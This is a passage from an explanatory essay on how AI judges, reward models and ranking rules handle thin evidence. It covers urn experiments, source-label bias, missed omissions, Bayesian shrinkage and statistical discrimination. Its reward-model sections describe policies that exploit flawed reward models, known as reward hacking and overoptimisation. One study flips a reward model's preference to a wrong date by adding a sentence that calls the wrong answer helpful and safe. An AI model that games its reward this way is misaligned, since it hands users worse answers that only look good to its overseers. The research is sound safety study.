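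In January 2026, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues gave language models a choice between two urns in *Sparks of Rationality*. One urn had 25 red and 25 black balls, the other had 50 balls in an unspecified mix, and drawing red from either paid the same prize. Most of the models, including Qwen3 with four billion and eight billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B, chose the urn with the known mix almost every time. One version of Olmo3 split its choices evenly, but only because it chose by the order in which the options appeared.

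The four-billion-parameter Qwen3 was cautious when the odds were missing, but it did not dislike risk in general. When the odds were known and it could reason before answering, it took a gamble almost exactly when the average payoff was higher than the sure amount.

The experiment by Tak and colleagues doesn't establish their conclusion that language models are far more averse to ambiguity than people, because its design leaves two other explanations. First, only red paid, so a model that expected the unknown urn to have fewer red balls would be right to avoid it. Ruling this out requires the second bet, in which black pays. Second, the two urns are equally good for anyone who considers every mix equally likely. A model that preferred the known urn only to break ties would choose it every time, yet might switch if the unknown urn paid one cent more. Tak and colleagues varied the prize, but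 always by the same amount for both urns. Raising the prize on only the unknown urn until the model switched would measure how strong the aversion is.

Even a tie-breaking rule would affect a judge that compares many equally good options, because the well-documented one would win every tie. If the aversion is strong, it could penalize uncertainty enough to explain a preference for C over D. The urn results do not show which explanation applies to the shopping agents, which were different models doing a different task.

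### Authors of unknown origin

AI judges also respond to information about who wrote an answer. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues attached invented labels to pairs of answers in February 2026, then swapped the labels and asked the judge again without changing the answers. They took 100 pairs from a collection of explanations written for Reddit and 100 from a collection of creative writing.

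Two of the six judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared answers labelled as coming from a named kind of author with answers labelled as coming from "an unknown source". The table shows how much swapping the labels changed the share of verdicts for the first answer, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the judge favoured the named kind of author.

| Judge and type of text | Human or unknown | Language model or unknown |
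|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, explanations | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, explanations | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, creative writing | 14 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, creative writing | 6 | 2 |

For explanations, GPT-4o also favoured a human expert over an unknown source by 18 points. The ranking was therefore expert, human, language model, unknown.

Ranking "unknown" last is more revealing than preferring experts. An unknown source must be an expert, some other person or a language model, so its expected quality should be an average of the three, weighted by how common each is. That average can't fall below the worst of the three. Ranking "unknown" below all of them amounts to a penalty for missing information, unless the judge assumes that people hide the source of bad answers.

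The evidence for that last step is weak. With 100 pairs, a difference of two to four points comes from a net change of only two to four verdicts. The wording of the labels may also have contributed. They described human answers as "written" but answers from language models and unknown sources as "generated", which could lead a judge to treat an unknown source as a machine. The gap between expert and unknown sources is much larger and harder to dismiss, but it could come as much from judges favoring experts as from judges penalizing unknown sources.

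Neither judge mentioned the source in any of its explanations for these verdicts, so a developer would not have found this effect by reading the explanations. Swapping the labels and comparing the verdicts reveals it, but requires running each comparison twice.

### Gaps that judges overlook

In the cases so far, the prompt made the lack of evidence visible through a small number, an unspecified mix or the word "unknown". When the prompt gives no such sign, AI judges often treat an option favorably despite the lack of evidence.

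Some experiments withhold information from the judge while leaving the work unchanged. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had language models grade essays from the Thai bar exam with and without the official grading regulation. Without it, GPT-5.4 Pro's average mark rose by 0.87 points. Removing the model answer instead changed one mark by as much as 3.5 points. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the three AI judges fell from 0.77 with all the materials to 0.57 without the regulation and 0.47 without the model answer. Agreement among human examiners who had all the materials was 0.36.

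Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) give an example of this in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. A user asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them, although one gave a range of prices per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer passed it three times out of three, since a refusal to guess looks responsible. When the same judge could also read the passages, it flagged the mistake.

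On a larger set of claims, Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad items that a judge flags and the share of good items that it leaves alone. Random guessing gives 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source material and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for the missing source. Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether the judges flagged too few items or too many, because both kinds of error lower it.

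Extra material can also make a judge harsher. When Kumar and colleagues supplied a plausible document that was not the true source, unfounded complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer. Zheng's irrelevant reviews, by contrast, raised a product's chances. Irrelevant material can therefore help or hurt an option, depending partly on whether the judge treats it as attention to the option or as a standard the option has to meet.

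Feedback from a judge that lacks information can make answers worse. In one experiment, a language model revised its answers after receiving comments from a judge that could not see the instructions, and the share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without giving it any comments raised the share to 87%. Most real judges would see at least the user's request, but the harm was nearly as large when the judge saw the request without the detailed requirements.

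Other experiments remove information from the option. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied notes that AI systems write after medical consultations. In August 2026 they released 500 pairs of notes, each pairing a sound note with a version containing one error. In about 60% of the pairs the error was a missing fact, and in the rest it was an added or altered one. The judge read the consultation transcript along with each note, so it had the information it needed to find the error.

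Across eight judge designs, notes with an added or altered fact scored lower than the sound version of the same note 79% to 94% of the time. Notes with a missing fact scored lower only 50% to 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Doctors do not seem to have this weakness, since reviewing physicians in an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

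The notes in each pair also differ in quality, since a note that leaves out an important finding is worse. Removing the finding hardly lowered the score, even though it made the note less complete and gave the judge less to go on. The difference in quality makes this result more surprising for anyone who expects AI judges to penalize thin descriptions. A seller who leaves an awkward detail out of a product listing might benefit in the same way, although nobody tested that here.

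Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission leaves the judge with no text to check. Rewording the prompt or taking a vote among several judgements did not make detection usable. Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note helped, because it made the gaps visible. A single prompt that did this flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound notes. A longer procedure that checked each fact separately flagged 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Both still missed most of the omissions, especially when the missing fact also appeared under another heading in the note.

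Checklists can have the same weakness. A note that mentions no test results will pass the item "contains no invented test results", so a list of prohibitions favours the answer that makes the fewest claims. Adding an item such as "reports the patient's blood pressure" gives the judge something to look for.

A researcher could test directly whether visibility makes the difference by showing a judge the same product listing twice, once with the warranty line deleted and once with the line "warranty: not stated". The product and the available facts would be identical, so any difference in the score would come from drawing attention to the gap.

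## How reward models err where training data are thin

When a reward model scores an answer about Faroese grammar, neither the prompt nor the answer shows how many of its training comparisons were about Faroese. An AI judge, by contrast, can read that a product has six reviews. The reward model still has to return a score, which may be too high or too low.

### Why the score does not move toward an average

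In the shrinkage formula, the number of reviews, n, determines how far a product's score can move from the prior mean. The standard Bradley-Terry loss has no equivalent term. It measures error only on the recorded pairs, so it doesn't directly limit the score of a response unlike any in those pairs. The reward model scores such a response by extending whatever patterns fit the recorded pairs.

Suppose all the training answers have between 50 and 300 words, annotators tended to prefer the longer ones, and the reward model learns to add one point per 100 words. The longest training answers get 3 points for length, but a rambling 2,000-word answer would get 20. If a user asks for the capital of Peru, the answer "Lima" would get almost none, although it is all the user needs. The model overrates the long answer and underrates the short one because it applies the same rule to lengths that are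 absent from its training data.

Ordinary training restrains scores a little. Developers often make only one pass over the comparisons, so the weights on features that never appear in them stay near their starting values. But developers don't choose those values to match the average quality of similar answers.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ. If a response appears in no comparison, an ideal evaluator would still expect its reward to be μ, however many comparisons there are between other responses. Part of the paper's proof uses a reward model that scores each response by its posterior mean. Since posterior means remove the optimizer's curse, optimising harder against such a model can stop raising the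 true reward but can't lower it.

The independence assumption is extreme, since a real reward model is useful only because it generalises from one response to others. Even so, the result implies that if harder optimisation lowers the true reward, the reward model's scores were not posterior means.

### Common words and familiar text

Some evidence suggests that reward models overrate what is familiar. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models, with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored about 128,000 or 256,000 answers. The researchers repeated this for the "best" and "worst" thing ever, and tested whether words that are more frequent in English got higher scores.

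| Question | Models that favoured frequent words | The same, after controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The researchers controlled for sentiment because positive words are more common in English, so a model that rightly preferred positive answers would seem to prefer frequent ones. Sentiment explains much of the pattern in the first two rows but can't explain the third, where the good answers are negative words.

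"Best" and "greatest" mean nearly the same thing here, and each model's scores for the two questions were highly correlated. The adjusted counts still differ (two and five), which suggests that many of these effects are close to the threshold of significance.

Christian and colleagues suspect that reward models inherit the preference for common words from the language models they are built on, which learn during pretraining to predict common words. Alternatively, common words may be better answers. "Love" may be a better reply than an obscure synonym, and this regression includes no separate measure of answer quality. It also uses a word's frequency in English, which is only a rough guide to how often the word appeared in the comparisons.

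Rare words did not always score badly. One model gave "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own, a score of 4.22, higher than the 4.09 it gave "wonder". Low scores can also have causes other than rarity. Another model placed "homosexuals" almost at the bottom of its vocabulary, which Christian and colleagues attribute to training data in which answers mentioning identity groups are disproportionately rejected. More comparisons of the same kind would not correct this bias.

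AI judges also seem to prefer familiar text. Stureborg and colleagues (2024) found that judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, according to the literature review in *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025). A text's perplexity is lower when a language model gives its tokens higher probabilities. If the model gave every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) cites a finding by Park and colleagues that judges also prefer answers describing commonly encountered knowledge.

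Predictable text may be better text, so showing that judges overrate it requires an independent measure of quality. Spiliopoulou and colleagues had such a measure for one kind of familiar text, which is the judge's own writing. Nine language models answered 596 prompts, human raters scored the answers, and the same nine models then judged them. The researchers fitted an equation that, leaving out terms for the judge, the model family and the quality being rated, is

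judge's score = α + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer)

γ measures how much a judge favours its own answer over an equally good one by another model. It was positive for the two GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about zero for two older Claude models and negative for Llama 3 8B. This suggests that familiarity isn't the whole explanation, because a model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, which should have led all nine judges to favour their own answers.

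### Less reliable is not the same as lower

AI judges have also been trained on far less text in some languages than in others. Fu and Liu had five language models judge the same answers in different languages, covering 25 languages and five tasks. They measured agreement between the verdicts with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between languages averaged only about 0.3 and was especially poor for languages with little training text. On mathematics problems, the kappa between one model's verdicts in Telugu and its verdicts in English was 0.002. Larger models were not reliably more consistent.

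Kappa can make a judge look worse than it is when nearly all the verdicts are the same. Every answer in this test was a reference answer, so a perfect judge would have marked them all correct. If a judge wrongly rejected 3% of answers in each of two languages, with independent errors, its verdicts would match 94% of the time but kappa would be 0. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of answers on one task with a kappa of 0.14. Uniform verdicts are a weaker explanation for low kappa in mathematics, where the five models accepted between 56% and 85% of the answers.

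These results show that judges are less reliable in such languages, but they don't show that judges generally give lower scores there. All the answers in the test were correct, so a mistake could only lower a score, and the test could not show whether judges would accept wrong answers. Fu and Liu cite an earlier study by Hada and colleagues in which AI judges scored multilingual text higher than human raters did. A judge that is weak in a language might therefore give its speakers scores that are too high.

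### What happens under optimisation

The main evidence that reward models overrate unfamiliar responses comes from experiments that optimise a language model against a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed a true score to compare with the reward model's score. Human ratings were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with six billion parameters as the truth. They used this model to label pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models of three million to three billion parameters on those labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones.

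The smaller model's score kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell, a pattern they called overoptimisation. For best-of-n selection, the true score followed

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Gao and colleagues found that when a reward model picks the best of n responses, the true score follows the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the true score would peak at 1.0 when the reward model chooses among about 150 responses and fall to 0.83 when it chooses among 8,000. They worked out the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000. A similar formula, d(α − β log d), fitted the results for reinforcement learning.

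More training data raised the true score and reduced the decline. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Ordinary noise explains part of the gap between the two scores. If a reward model's score is the true reward plus independent normal noise, each extra point of score raises the expected true reward by a fixed fraction of a point, as in the shrinkage formula. Noise alone would therefore make the true reward rise more slowly than the score, but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the training data. Their example is a reward model that learns that longer answers are better and applies the rule at lengths where it no longer holds. They had seen optimised language models write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

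Unequal noise could also make true quality fall as scores rise, even if the reward model is right on average about every kind of response. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for familiar responses and 0.5 for the 1% that are unfamiliar. Responses that score 0.5 have an average true quality of 0.45, and those that score 1.0 have an average of 0.80. At a score of 1.5, the average drops to 0.46, because 94% of responses with that score are unfamiliar ones whose errors happened to raise their scores. If the errors are normally distributed, the average eventually rises again at higher scores. An evaluator that could identify unfamiliar responses would lower its estimate for one that scored 1.5 to 0.40, and rank it below a familiar response that scored 0.5.

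If reward models err because responses are unfamiliar, collecting new comparisons should help. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final true score by β·d·log k. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round but did not test this.

Aouad and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment in September 2026 with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the truth, and they trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each, they found the highest true reward that best-of-n selection could reach on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. They also proved an upper limit on the gain for their simplified model:

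gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is large, the amount of data limits the gain. If pM is 300, the gain is at most 3.6σ, and with 500 times as much data it is at most 5.0σ. Optimising harder is therefore worthwhile only if the number of comparisons also grows enormously.

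In the experiments, the peak true reward rose about as slowly as the theory predicts. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, while one based on M itself explained only 57.1%. The exact shape is uncertain because a curve based on log M explained 99.0%. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the pattern persisted but was somewhat less tidy.

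Both studies used another reward model as the "truth", and it may share errors with the models trained on its labels. Real people could disagree with all of them. The decline also doesn't appear at every level of optimisation. Results from the ordinary reward model that Xu and colleagues compared with PET kept improving up to 128 samples, perhaps because that was too few to reach the decline.

### Robots that almost succeed

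Reward models can overrate unfamiliar behaviour even when nobody is optimising against them. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three reward models that score videos of robots at work. Such models learn mostly from successful attempts, because failures are expensive to stage and researchers often remove them from datasets.

One of the three, ReWind, is trained to score a successful video 0.5 halfway through and 1 at the end. To create examples of failure, its developers alter successful videos, for example by shuffling them, and set the score to 0. A shuffled video looks little like a video of a robot that completes most of a task and then knocks something over. In one test, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on a table without hitting a bowl. The robot hit the bowl, but all three models still gave it high scores.

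Tian and colleagues also compared the models' rankings with those of people who had watched the same attempts. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, and on 52% to 62% for tool use; guessing would give 50%. The models therefore rank complex behaviour badly, but the evidence that they overrate failures comes mainly from individual videos. Tool use is also harder to judge for reasons other than a lack of recorded failures.

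In a more direct test, the researchers added examples of failures to the prompt of one of the models, which uses GPT-5 to score videos. Written descriptions of typical failures barely helped. Videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment scores for those videos improved it by about 10% even on the hardest tasks. The researchers had selected those scores to agree with human preferences, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning what people want rather than from seeing more failures.

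Whether a reward model scores an option too high or too low depends on what its training data lack. A model trained almost entirely on successful attempts has learned little that would lead it to score any attempt low. The comparisons used to train reward models for language models always include a losing response, so they don't have this gap.

### Why both patterns can be true

A reward model can underrate unfamiliar responses on average and still give its highest scores to unfamiliar responses that don't deserve them. Suppose every response has a true quality of zero. The reward model's scores average zero for familiar responses, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and −0.3 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Given one response of each kind, it scores the familiar one higher 72% of the time. The table shows what happens when it scores more responses.

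| Responses of each kind | Average highest score, familiar | Average highest score, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.32 |

Christian and colleagues measured a bias against the unfamiliar across the whole vocabulary, while Gao and colleagues studied the responses with the highest scores. A developer who tested only random pairs could conclude that the reward model is too conservative, then train a language model toward the few strange responses it badly overrates. This is another example of the optimizer's curse, which a bias against the unfamiliar is not enough to prevent.

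A search can also find errors close to familiar text, so rarity is an imperfect guide to where a reward model will fail. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a method that finds the words to which a response's score is most sensitive, has GPT-4o rephrase them without changing the meaning, and repeats this until the reward model's preference flips. In a simpler example, the reward model at first preferred the right date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence, but switched to the wrong date after the researchers added a warning to the right answer and a sentence calling the wrong one helpful and safe.

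### Estimating what a reward model does not know

Developers most often estimate the uncertainty, u, with an ensemble. They train several reward models from different random starting points and set u to the standard deviation of the models' scores.

Only differences between scores affect the training loss. If one model gives two responses 1 and 2, and another gives them 11 and 12, both score the second response one point higher, but the standard deviation of their scores for each response is about 7. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a term to the loss that pulls scores toward zero. It adds another that keeps each model near its own random starting point, so the models stay different. To reduce computation, the models in each ensemble share one language model and train only small parts separately, either 20 small scoring networks or eight sets of adapter weights.

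In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues used ensembles to penalise uncertain responses and found that this reduced overoptimisation. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded the same year that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

Disagreement between the models in an ensemble can't reveal an error that they all make. If five reward models all overrate long answers by three points, that error adds nothing to their standard deviation or to the penalty. Such shared errors seem likely when the models have the same pretrained model and the same comparisons. All ten reward models in Christian's study favoured frequent words when scoring answers to a question about the best thing ever. The study also found weak signs that models built on the same language model ranked tokens more alike than their benchmark results would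 predict. Ensembles built from different pretrained models should share fewer errors, though their models could still learn the same mistakes from the same annotators.

Another method, the Laplace approximation, needs only one reward model. The language model turns each response into a list of numbers, z, and the score is a weighted sum of them, θᵀz. The weights θ have a normal prior centred on zero, with variance 1/λ. After training, developers approximate the posterior with a normal distribution around the best-fitting weights, which gives

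u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + Σ(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

The sum runs over all comparisons, with z⁺ for the winner and z⁻ for the loser. This is the simplified version in *RewardUQ*, which counts every comparison equally. If there is a single feature and the two responses differ by one unit in each of n comparisons, u is |z|/√(λ + n). If λ and z are both 1, u is 1 with no comparisons and 0.1 after 99.

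This reward model does shrink its weights toward zero. A feature that never differs between the two responses in a comparison gets a weight of zero, so it adds nothing to the score but still adds to the uncertainty. But the estimated uncertainty, u, depends entirely on z, the numbers the language model gives a response. If a strange response gets nearly the same numbers as a familiar one, u will be small.

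Mean-variance models output two numbers for each response, an expected reward and a variance. They learn to predict a high variance where preferences are noisy, such as for jokes that divide annotators. More data would not reduce most of this uncertainty. For an unfamiliar response, the predicted variance is an extrapolation and can be as wrong as the expected reward.

*RewardUQ* compares the two kinds of ensemble, the Laplace method and a fourth method, which scores each response 20 times with different parts of the network randomly switched off. It does not test mean-variance models. The researchers trained on three sets of between 62,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested on a standard benchmark, RewardBench. They called a prediction confident if the intervals for the two responses, r ± βu, did not overlap, and ranked the methods by

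C₁ / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − C₂ / ((1 − W) + 0.2W)

W is the share of comparisons the model gets right, C₁ the share it gets right confidently, and C₂ the share it gets wrong confidently. A model with W = 80%, C₁ = 50% and C₂ = 4% would score 0.48. Doubling C₂ to 8% would lower the score to 0.37.

The Laplace method did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on one of the three training sets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that started from a model already tuned on about 26 million comparisons were more accurate, and more often both confident and correct, than those that started from a general language model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

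Calibration was reasonable on average. When a well-calibrated model gives one response an 80% chance of being preferred, people prefer it about 80% of the time. The average gap between predicted and actual rates was typically below 10 percentage points. Actual rates fell outside the predicted bounds by less than 4 points on average, though one ensemble did much worse at the largest model size. Wide bounds can keep this second error low, since an interval from 0% to 100% is never wrong. The researchers had also set limits on both errors when choosing each method's settings.

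An average error can hide large errors on unfamiliar comparisons, the cases that matter most here. If predictions are off by 2 points on 95% of comparisons and by 50 points on the unfamiliar 5%, the average error is only 4.4 points. *RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out tests in which a language model optimises against the reward model, so its results do not show whether the intervals hold for the responses that optimisation would find.

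Tian and colleagues doubt that better uncertainty estimates could replace missing data. Developers who have recorded only successes can't measure how often failures get high scores (false positives). For language models, the missing cases are the strange, high-scoring responses, and people would have to judge a sample of them before anyone could check the uncertainty estimates.

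## What each correction gains and costs

The right way to treat options with little evidence depends on what the ranking is for. The table shows scores for the four phone accessories from earlier sections under four rules, with each option's rank in brackets. The lower and upper bounds are one posterior standard deviation below and above the posterior mean.

| Option | Reviews | Raw average | Posterior mean | Lower bound | Upper bound |
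|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 4.60 (2) | 4.58 (1) | 4.47 (1) | 4.69 (2) |
| B | 6 | 4.90 (1) | 4.48 (2) | 4.05 (2) | 4.91 (1) |
| C | 154 | 3.10 (tied 3) | 3.11 (4) | 3.01 (3) | 3.22 (4) |
| D | 29 | 3.10 (tied 3) | 3.17 (3) | 2.94 (4) | 3.40 (3) |

No two rules give the same order. The raw average is a fair record of what past buyers thought, but it overrates products with a few lucky reviews. The posterior mean suits someone who is buying one accessory and wants the best result on average. The lower bound suits someone who would lose more from a bad product than they would gain from a slightly better one. The upper bound suits a shop that will make many more sales and can learn from them.

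Correcting for popularity has no column because it changes the evidence, not the ranking rule. A shop that reweights its ratings to make up for uneven exposure still has to choose one of these rules to rank the results.

### The best estimates may not give the best list

Suppose the shop wants to put a badge on the best tenth of its accessories. Ranking by posterior mean seems the obvious method, but Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Invidious Comparisons*, show that it is not the best one when some options have noisier evidence than others. The shop should instead rank each option by the probability that its true quality is above the cutoff, t:

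P(θ ≥ t) = Φ((posterior mean − t) / posterior SD)

where Φ is again the normal cumulative probability. Under the prior for phone accessories, the best tenth are those above 4.64 stars. A has a 28% chance of being one of them and B has a 35% chance, although A has the higher posterior mean. A has so many reviews that it is probably just below the cutoff, while B could be well above it. For a badge that covers the best fifth, the cutoff falls to 4.33 stars, and A leads by 99% to 64%.

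These figures ignore the five-star limit, which reduces B's chances more than A's. If the prior stops at five stars, A is more likely than B to be in the top tenth, and B leads only for a shorter list. For the top twentieth, B's chance is 21% and A's is 12%.

The formula also shows how a bonus and a penalty can serve the same aim. If the shop lists every option whose probability is at least λ, it is listing the options for which

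posterior mean + z × posterior SD ≥ t, where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − λ)

A shop with many places to fill might have to accept options with a 30% chance. Then z is 0.52, and uncertain options get a bonus. If the shop wants to be 80% sure of each badge, z is −0.84, and uncertain options get a penalty.

The gain from using the ideal rule can be small. Gu and Koenker simulated teachers, using a distribution of ability estimated from Los Angeles test scores, and tried to list the worst 5% while keeping wrong names to about 5% of the list or less. Ranking by the tail probability found 55% of these teachers, and ranking by the posterior mean found 52%.

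A badly chosen ranking rule can do much more damage. When the aim was to find the worst 1% of teachers, with no limit on how many could be wrongly named, ranking by raw averages found 70% and ordinary shrinkage found 73%. Ranking by p-value, which measures the strength of the evidence that a teacher differs from a fixed standard, found only 37%. A teacher slightly below the standard with many test scores can have a more extreme p-value than a far worse teacher with few. An evaluator that ranks options by its confidence that they are above average makes the same mistake at the top of the list.

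No rule can make up for very noisy data. Gu and Koenker also ranked 3,230 American kidney dialysis centres by death rates from 2004 to 2006. They estimated that if raw rates were used to list the worst 4% of centres, 54% of those listed would not belong there. Using the posterior mean or the tail probability instead would lower that to 52%. When they graded the centres in successive three-year periods, only 44% of those with the top grade kept it in the next period.

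### When one group's evidence is noisier

Shrinkage has a different effect when the evidence about one group of people is less precise. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, analysed employers who predict a worker's ability from a test:

prediction = (1 − γ) × group average + γ × test score

The weight γ is the variance of ability divided by the variance of test scores, so it is lower for a group whose scores contain more noise. Suppose ability averages 50 in two groups, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. If the noise in the test has a standard deviation of 5 for the first group and 10 for the second, γ is 0.8 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The noisier test hurts strong members of the second group and helps weak ones. Applicants whose true ability is 70 get an average prediction of 66 in the first group and 60 in the second. For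 applicants whose true ability is 30, the averages are 34 and 40.

Aigner and Cain did not count this as economic discrimination against the group, because its average pay would still match its average ability. But subtracting one posterior standard deviation as a penalty for uncertainty lowers the average prediction to 45.5 in the precisely measured group and 42.9 in the noisier one, so the noisier group as a whole loses out. Aigner and Cain suggested such caution as a possible cause of lower pay for Black workers, whose abilities they thought existing tests measured less reliably. They doubted that it could explain the large actual pay gaps, partly because big firms can spread the risk and less cautious employers would bid up the underpaid workers' wages.

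Selection makes the differences larger. The table assumes groups of equal size with the abilities and test noise above. The last column gives the average ability of those selected when there are places for 10% of applicants.

| Rule | 10% selected: precise / noisy group | 90% selected: precise / noisy group | Average ability, 10% selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 7.4% / 12.6% | 92.6% / 87.4% | 63.6 |
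| Posterior mean | 12.6% / 7.4% | 87.4% / 92.6% | 64.2 |
| Lower bound | 15.2% / 4.8% | 90.2% / 89.8% | 64.0 |
| Upper bound | 9.8% / 10.2% | 84.8% / 95.2% | 64.0 |
| Equal shares by raw score | 10% / 10% | 90% / 90% | 64.1 |

With a high threshold, raw scores favour the noisier group because luck gives it more extreme scores. Shrinkage overcorrects if the goal is equal representation, since few members of the noisier group can move far enough from the average. With a low threshold, both effects reverse. A bank that uses shrinkage and approves nine in ten loan applicants would reject more of the precisely measured group, because it has clear evidence against that group's weakest applicants.

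Dorst and Salow's *Bayesian Injustice* gives an example with a very high threshold. A graduate programme admits ten of 200 applicants. Half the applicants come from prestigious universities and half from lesser-known ones, and the two groups are equally qualified. The committee is more familiar with the prestigious universities, so it can judge their applicants more precisely. In a typical year, eight of the ten places go to applicants from prestigious universities. A strong applicant from a prestigious university has a 73% chance of admission, while an equally strong one from a lesser-known university has a 26% chance. Dorst and Salow call this unfair even though nobody on the committee is prejudiced and every estimate is rational.

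Giving each group its own prior mean, as George and colleagues did for small hospitals, helps only if the groups differ on average, so it would change nothing in the table. Where groups do differ, it makes predictions more accurate but gives equally able people different scores. If one group's average is five points lower, its members score one point less than equally able outsiders when γ is 0.8 for both groups, and 2.5 points less when γ is 0.5. Aigner and Cain point out that the lower average may come from discrimination in schooling, in which case the prior would carry that discrimination into hiring.

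Better measurement deals with the cause. Dorst and Salow call learning more about the poorly measured group "levelling up" and ignoring the extra information about the other group "levelling down". In the example with 10% selected, levelling up by giving both groups the more precise test raises the average ability of those selected from 64.2 to 65.7. Levelling down also treats the groups equally, but it lowers the average by nearly two points, to 62.4.

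The drawback of levelling up is its cost. Halving the noise takes four independent tests per person, and more than four if the tests share errors. The variance of an average of k equally noisy measurements is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ρ at 0.5, four tests reduce the noise from 10 points only to 7.9, and no number of tests gets it below 7.1. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, applies the same formula to biases that judges share. Twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduce bias only about as much as 1.1 independent judges would. A developer who adds AI judges built from similar training data may therefore get more consistent scores with almost the same bias.

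Reserved places have a smaller downside. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) proves that selecting equal shares of two equally able groups always gives higher average quality than ranking everyone by raw score. In the table, it raises the average from 63.6 to 64.1. The average rises because raw scores give too many places to lucky members of the group with noisier scores, so a quota can help the group with more precise evidence.

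A quota doesn't help anyone identify the strong members of a group. It slightly lowers average quality if the evaluator already uses the correct shrinkage, and it can lower quality much more if the groups' abilities differ. In the hiring study by Li and colleagues, a quota sharply lowered the estimated yield. Emelianov and colleagues found that giving groups equal shares of a shortlist can reduce the quality of the final selection when a second stage reveals candidates' true ability, though the possible loss was much smaller than the gain in other cases.

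### How sellers can exploit each rule

Sellers respond to a shop's ranking rule. The table shows how many fake five-star reviews a new accessory would need to overtake A, and how much an accessory with 200 reviews averaging 3.0 stars would gain if its seller relisted it as new.

| Rule | Fake reviews needed to overtake A | Gain from relisting, in stars |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 1 | No score until the first review |
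| Posterior mean | 7 | 0.72 |
| Lower bound | 16 | 0.10 |
| Upper bound | 2 | 1.34 |

The lower bound gives the best protection against both tricks, but it gives sellers another reason to buy reviews. If the seller of D bought 125 reviews that averaged 3.1 stars, the same as D's real reviews, D's lower bound would rise from 2.94 to 3.01, while its posterior mean would fall from 3.17 to 3.11. A penalty for uncertainty can therefore make even mediocre reviews worth buying, which favours sellers with money. Fake reviews are also easier to make convincing when they don't have to be enthusiastic.

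Correcting for popularity can give a fake rating more influence. In the earlier film example, each rating from a non-fan of the genre had a weight of 20. If the site divided the weighted total by all 100 people, a fake five-star rating from an account that looked like a non-fan's would raise the film's estimated average by one star. Capping the weights would reduce this effect but would bring back some of the original bias.

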